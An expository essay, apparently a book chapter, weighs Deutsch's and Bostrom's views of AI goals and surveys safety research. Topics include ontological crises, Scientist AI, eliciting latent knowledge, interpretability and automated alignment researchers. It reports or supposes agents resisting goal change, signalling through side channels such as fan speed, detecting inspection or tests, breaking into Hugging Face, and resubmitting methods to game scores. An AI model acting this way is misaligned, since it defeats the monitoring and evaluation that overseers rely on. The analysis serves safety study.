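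An agent may even have a reason to resist changing its goals. If the pi machine came to care about patients, it would return the electricity and calculate fewer digits. That would be a loss by its current goal, so it should protect that goal from change. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

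People don't behave much like this. Bostrom mentions someone who decides to have a child, knowing that she will come to love the child for its own sake, although she doesn't especially like children now. He suggests that she may already have wanted to become a person who loves someone that way. Deutsch could say instead that she found a better idea of how to live. Her decision fits both accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

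Bostrom and Deutsch also use different terms. Bostrom defines "intelligence" to exclude the choice of final goals, while Deutsch reserves "thinking" for the creation of explanations. Both could be right if excellent planners and creators of explanations were separate kinds of machine. But Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that might exploit undiscovered physical phenomena, which would probably require new explanations. So they disagree about whether a system can create far-reaching explanations of the world while one of its ideas, its final goal, is exempt from criticism, and Deutsch thinks the exemption would cripple it.

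The evidence so far is against a strong version of Deutsch's premise. Kepler found his third law without giving up his belief in divine harmonies. Astra had to prove or disprove conjectures that other people had chosen, and one of its proofs seems to contain a new idea. Deutsch could answer that Kepler was free to give up his belief, and that solving a given problem is a small part of creating knowledge. That may be so, but a system doesn't need all of human creativity to be dangerous. It would be dangerous even if it could create explanations only in chemistry, for a goal it never questioned.

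Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that developers are likely to build a pi machine or that they could easily give a machine the goal they want. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers the plan of building artificial moral agents, which would share people's values instead of merely acting in line with them. The paper questions whether anyone can build them and argues that the agents' values might differ from ours anyway, especially if they were autonomous. Deutsch would accept that last point. He compares fears of rogue AGIs with the fear that young people will grow up to reject their parents' values, which many of them do without becoming a danger to anyone.

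### When a new explanation changes what a goal means

Even an agent determined to keep its goal may find that the goal no longer makes sense. Doctors once treated a stopped heart as the mark of death. Then they learned to restart hearts, and to keep a heart beating in a patient whose brain would never work again. A machine told to prevent deaths under the old definition would keep such patients on ventilators indefinitely. To do what the people who gave the order intended, it would need to work out what they cared about.

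An agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists and how those things behave. The agent faces an ontological crisis if its goal refers to things in that model and it then adopts a better model without them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

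He tried out a solution on a much simpler case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc looks for a translation *φ* that gives, for each new place *s*, the probability that it corresponds to each old place *o*. The value of a new place is then

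*U*new(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*o* | *s*) *U*old(*o*)

To choose *φ*, a program also looks for a translation in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model can substitute for the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the result of a step there, and translates the answer back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts. The observations the two models predict should also match. The table shows the translation from the best of ten runs. Its last two rows give the value of each new place for an agent that wanted to be at the fourth old place, as in de Blanc's example, and for one that wanted to be at the third.

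| New place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old place | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal was old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the right-hand end, as expected. The agent in the last row goes to the fourth place, which is more questionable. In the old corridor, the third place was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new one, those descriptions refer to different places, and the program in effect used the second. If the person who set the goal had been counting from the left, the agent would now be in the wrong place, and neither model of the corridor records what that person had in mind.

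De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation to use on large models. One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because their meaning to the agent doesn't depend on what it believes the world is made of. He rejects this because people care about the world rather than the signal, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

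Goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals, isn't enough to keep a goal fixed in a system that creates explanations. This matters to the dispute between Deutsch and Bostrom. Bostrom notes that an agent might have to restate its goal when its ideas about what exists change. To do that well, it would have to guess what the goal meant and look for faults in its guesses. It would then be treating the goal's meaning as a conjecture, even if it never questioned whether to have the goal.

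### What nobody can predict, and what people can still limit

Popper gave a general reason why nobody can foresee such changes. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what scientists will come to know (McDonough, 2021, *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*). He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, so there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and attempts to find laws of history are misguided. Malthus, for instance, predicted mass starvation from the farming methods of his day because he couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food.

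The crucial premise is that nobody can predict future knowledge. If a physicist announces on Monday the theory she will think of on Friday, she already has it on Monday. She can predict that she will have a theory by Friday, but not its content. Popper admitted that this remark falls short of a proof, but claimed to have one elsewhere. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary that no "scientific predictor", human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

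That result covers only self-prediction. A faster computer could run a copy of an AI system and reach its ideas first. The copy would be creating the ideas rather than predicting them, but developers could still read them before the original acted on them. But the copy's ideas would depend on the problems it met, and in a test these would differ from the ones the original would meet. If Deutsch is right about personhood, the test would also be an experiment on a person.

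Popper also accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will follow if a government cuts certain taxes. People can make similar predictions about a system whose ideas they can't foresee. Nobody could have written down Astra's proof of problem 548 in advance, but it was predictable that Lean would reject the proof if it contained a false step. Similarly, if a system can communicate only by answering yes or no once a day, it can send at most 2³⁰ different sequences of answers in 30 days, about a billion. That is too little information to describe the design of a machine, whatever the system has thought of, though a single false "yes" could still do harm.

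The limit of 30 bits assumes that the system can send out information only through its answers. The limit would no longer apply if the system found that it could also signal by changing the speed of its cooling fan, and a system that creates explanations is the kind most likely to find something like that. So people can prove limits on its behavior, but only from assumptions about the world that it may discover to be false.

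McDonough points out a related problem with Marx's predictions. Capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to bring them down and change their practices to prevent it. An AI system that reads about the tests and safeguards its developers rely on could likewise change its behavior and make a forecast of it wrong.

People may be able to predict what a system will try to do even when they can't predict how. A weak chess player can't foresee AlphaZero's moves but can be confident that it will try to win. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and better technology, possibly by means nobody has thought of. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, judged that the agents were mainly motivated by understanding how they were scored.

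Developers already combine claims about their models' goals with limits on what the models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The safeguards include monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model). Anthropic lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

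If nobody can foresee an AGI's ideas, as Popper's argument implies, then nobody can foresee whether they will be peaceful or dangerous. Deutsch's best defense is that he makes only a conditional prediction, that people who grow up with rights in an open society will generally not want to destroy it. This prediction comes from an explanation of how such societies work, and all the evidence for that explanation concerns humans.

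### Known weapons and new ones

Safety policy already treats passing on dangerous knowledge differently from creating it. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers weapons that somebody has already developed, and CB-2 covers novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's model reports, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

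Anthropic has changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams that had expert support. To meet it now, a model has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though the new wording seems harder to meet.

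Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model could replace scarce experts. Anthropic was less sure in June, when the card in *Claude Fable 5* also put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

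Popper's argument suggests why CB-2 is harder to test. For a known weapon, examiners can write down the correct steps and compare a model's answers with them. They can't do this for a novel weapon, because working out the correct steps would mean inventing the weapon. Instead, experts have to judge the model's work or test the model on harmless tasks that need similar skills. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, discusses how heavily the evaluation depends on human labor. The newest automated CB-2 test it identifies, in which a model designs RNA sequences, is from May.

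Anthropic's thresholds don't exactly match the distinction between transmitting and creating explanations. Someone could arrive at a novel weapon by trial and error, without knowing why it works. And a model that helps a novice with a known weapon may have to explain why his particular attempt failed, which no text describes. The thresholds depend on who could do harm with the model's help, and a model could cross either one without creating an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

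The distinction also affects what developers block. According to an Anthropic report on misuse, quoted in myportal.gr's *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης για την έρευνα βιολογικών*, the safeguards on older models were mainly meant to stop novices from reproducing known weapons. Developers can list those weapons and the steps for making them, but not weapons that nobody has invented yet. Anthropic therefore restricts its newer models from answering a wide range of biological questions whose answers have both peaceful and military uses.

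The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a case from May in which a scientist was using Claude to prepare a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed work would create mutations that help the virus spread and escape the immune system, and test them by passing the virus through live animals. Such research can help develop vaccines, but Anthropic found signs that a military research body was behind the application and banned the accounts. The company admits that it can't always tell weapons work from medicine, and it chose to block the research in doubtful cases.

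## Using explanations to make AI systems safer

Developers can limit the harm a capable system does by blocking some of its answers. Some researchers hope to use explanations to make the systems themselves safer. They would build AI that explains the world without acting in it, find information a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, or have AI systems study why other models misbehave.

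### A system that explains but has no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what caused the observations and gives each theory a probability. An *inference machine* then uses the theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is right.

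Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's fever will be gone tomorrow if she gives him an antibiotic. The world model assigns a 70% probability to a bacterial infection, in which case the fever would have a 90% chance of being gone, and 30% to a virus, in which case the chance would be 20%. The inference machine combines these into an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, without having to choose one theory.

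Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. A chess program has the goal of winning, but a program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal of this kind. Given the theories, each question has one correct probability, so an ideal Scientist AI's answer couldn't depend on the effect it would have.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how the nonprofit, whose research Bengio directs, would train such a system. The training data would separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the system would have to explain why people write what they write instead of imitating them. Training would also never reward the system for what happens after people act on its answers.

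LawZero's main technical result of 2026 is an argument that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. According to the argument, a predictor could cause serious harm only by being dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, which nothing in the training encourages. The argument also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could start from. However, an honest predictor could also make coordinated errors. One false theory about how a virus spreads, for example, could make it underestimate the danger in hundreds of answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call their arguments in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* semi-formal. LawZero's list of research in late November 2026 did not include a trained Scientist AI.

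If Deutsch is right that creating explanations requires the freedom to choose one's own problems, a Scientist AI would be safe but would never explain much. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hold that an AI can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens. In their design, a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. This resembles conjecture and criticism, with people choosing the problems. Astra's proofs of other people's conjectures suggest that this division of labour between people and AI can work in mathematics, but Astra is not a Scientist AI.

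### How an explainer could still act

Bengio and colleagues argue that predictions are enough to design an experiment, even though choosing one is a kind of action. Suppose two theories are equally probable. If both give a 90% chance of a positive result, the experiment can't help decide between them. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the result provides on average 0.53 bits of information about which is right. An ordinary program can compare the two experiments and recommend the second, and a person can reject the recommendation. But the most informative way to learn how a virus spreads might be to release it, so someone still has to decide which experiments are acceptable. Their 2026 design puts any agency the system needs into separate code that people can audit, and the predictor screens what that code does.

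An answer can also influence the event it predicts. Suppose a bank's depositors will panic if the system forecasts a run, and stay calm otherwise. Either a 90% or a 5% forecast would then be accurate, and the one the system gives would determine whether there is a run. Bengio and colleagues would ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or can't affect anything. That question has a single answer, but perhaps not the one the bank's managers need, because their depositors can read the forecast.

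Finally, users could build an agent around the system by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a certain goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of the system estimate the harm from each question and answer, and block any whose estimated harm exceeds a set limit. A person who controls the software could remove the block, and the researchers concede that technical measures also need laws and treaties to support them. The harm would also be hard to estimate because, as *AI and World Models* (2026) points out, a guardrail has to forecast how people will behave as well as what will happen physically.

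### The diamond in the vault

A model can contain information that its output doesn't reveal. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the task of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*, and illustrated it with the example of a diamond in a guarded vault.

Suppose an AI system operates the locks and alarms of a vault that holds a diamond, using a model that predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. To predict the footage, the model may have had to represent the theft internally, but the footage it predicts still shows a diamond. The owners therefore train a second network, the *reporter*, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal activity, using cases that people have already judged.

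The reporter could learn to translate the information inside the model, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer. If people judged all 10,000 training cases correctly, either kind of reporter would get a perfect score. The two would give different answers only when the footage fools people, which is when the owners most need the truth. If people misjudged some of the training cases, training would favor the reporter that repeats their mistakes. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help, just as a longer record of barometer readings doesn't show whether the needle causes storms.

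Bengio and colleagues address the same problem by treating the truth of a statement as a hidden cause of what people say. But someone would still have to check that what the system labels "the diamond is there" refers to the diamond. The model might not represent the vault in terms of objects such as diamonds. The reporter would then need a translation like the one de Blanc's agent needed for its corridor.

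Pres and colleagues suggest training models to describe themselves accurately. If a model says that it would refuse one request but not another, researchers can make both requests and see whether it does. This check doesn't depend on human judgment of facts about the world. However, a model that always reports what a person would believe might also be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues also cite evidence that training for consistency can make a model's flattery worse.

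### Learning from a model by inspecting it

Another proposal, often called microscope AI, is to train a model to predict but never let it act. People would examine its internal workings to find out what it has learned, then use that knowledge themselves. The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero was a small trial of this idea, though the grandmasters seem to have gained skill rather than a general explanation.

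Finding something in a network is easier if you already know what to look for. Liu and colleagues could look for forces in their orbit network because Newton had already described them, but a scientist looking for a new law has no such description to work from. Microscope AI also leaves a capable model in existence, which somebody else might connect to tools.

Researchers can also disagree about what they have found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two explanations of the same network, published in 2023 and 2024, that both appeared valid but contradicted each other. Other explanations seemed plausible but turned out to match nothing inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require an explanation to refer to real parts of the network, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could fail. In 2025 they found that the methods in use often neglected simplicity and rarely tied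 separate findings together.

By late 2026, researchers could read many quantities from a network's activity and, in small cases, test whether the network used them. Such tests are necessary because a network can represent a quantity without using it, as Liao and Cao's pendulum network did with energy. Large models were still mostly unexplained. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats readings of a model's internal activity as indirect evidence about its safety, and lists a mechanistic understanding of how models generalize as future work.

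Models may also detect when someone is inspecting them. Researchers at LawZero altered the internal activity of language models while they processed one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. A model that can detect such changes might behave differently during testing.

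### What an explanation adds to a clean record

Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 tests. If it failed in 0.03% of such situations, the chance of it passing every test would be only about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. Even so, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures in a million uses. The calculation also applies only to situations like those tested, so it puts no limit on the failure rate in new kinds of situations.

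An explanation can go further because it gives the reason for the good behavior. The model may refuse to help with weapons because it recognizes the harm, or because it recognizes a test. Both accounts fit all 10,000 results, but they imply opposite behavior in real use. If researchers can find the model's internal signal for being tested, they can suppress it and repeat the requests. If the model still refuses, that counts against the second account and gives developers some reason to expect refusals in real use. They could still be wrong if they misidentified the signal, or if the model has another way to recognize a test.

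Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider *compact proofs* a promising way to check explanations. Researchers use their explanation of a network to prove that the network meets a minimum standard of performance on a whole class of inputs, including untested ones. Without an explanation, they might have to check every input. A poor explanation gives a longer proof or a weaker guarantee. But the early examples were very small networks, and nobody can yet define "safe" for a language model as precisely as such a proof requires.

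Most safety claims combine many uncertain findings, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that these may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each say that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption about how models work, that chance could be as high as 20%. Stating an explanation at least lets people see and criticize such an assumption, though an explanation that everyone accepts can itself be the assumption all ten papers share.

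### Automated safety researchers

Many researchers hope that AI systems will do much of this work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they report that the agents outperformed human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then tested whether such agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

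For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The method was then used to train a small model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour. The agents could see and build on each other's results.

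Each method's score came from three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark *b*, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.5 to 0.8 would have closed 60% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

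The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the misbehavior, the trained models did better in almost every case. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 also worked to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, they raised its score in such conversations to 65%. The released model scored 72%.

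The changes that produced these improvements also lowered the small models' scores for following instructions on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The researchers' check for lost abilities missed these drops because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

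But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would appear about 8 points better than it was. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions. Chen and colleagues don't regard the result as a direct comparison with people. It is stronger evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent, than that their ideas are better.

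### Better scores or better explanations

The agents did write down explanations. One small model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but answered Sydney when a passage said so. The agent that found the best method for the deception problem proposed that the model still encoded the right answer and that the misleading text changed its output. The agent trained the model on pairs of passages that differed only in whether the planted statement was true, so that the model would correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

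The best human idea rested on almost the same diagnosis, supported by a cited intervention. When researchers copied a model's internal activity on a neutral question into its processing of a pressured one, the model resisted the pressure in 86% of cases, up from 49%. The agent's success is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because the model might have improved for another reason, such as learning to open with a correction whenever a statement looked unfamiliar. The study scored the trained models but did not test the diagnoses separately.

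The methods worked on new benchmarks and larger models, so they have some reach. But the gunners' rule for aiming a cannon also had some reach, and it contained no explanation. Most of the agents' ideas came from published work, and 98% of their methods for addressing flattery used the same basic technique. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can find training methods that work, but little evidence that it created new explanations of the failures.

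This matters most for failures that nobody has measured. If pressure hides beliefs that a model still has, developers should also look for the problem in an agent that reports to a manager hoping for good news, even if no benchmark covers that case. They couldn't learn to look there from a higher score alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a benchmark their agents have nothing to improve. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

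One proposal is to train a forecaster on earlier generations of models to predict which failures the next generation will have. Developers could use its predictions to decide where to look, but it might miss a failure unlike any before, and they wouldn't learn from a correct prediction what to change.

Researchers might also ask agents to explain the failures directly, but the explanations would be hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if developers train agents to win reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones those reviewers miss. Such explanations could give safety researchers the illusions of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe. Later experiments would expose a mistaken explanation in most sciences, but in AI safety the first sign of the mistake could be how a dangerous system behaves after developers have released it.
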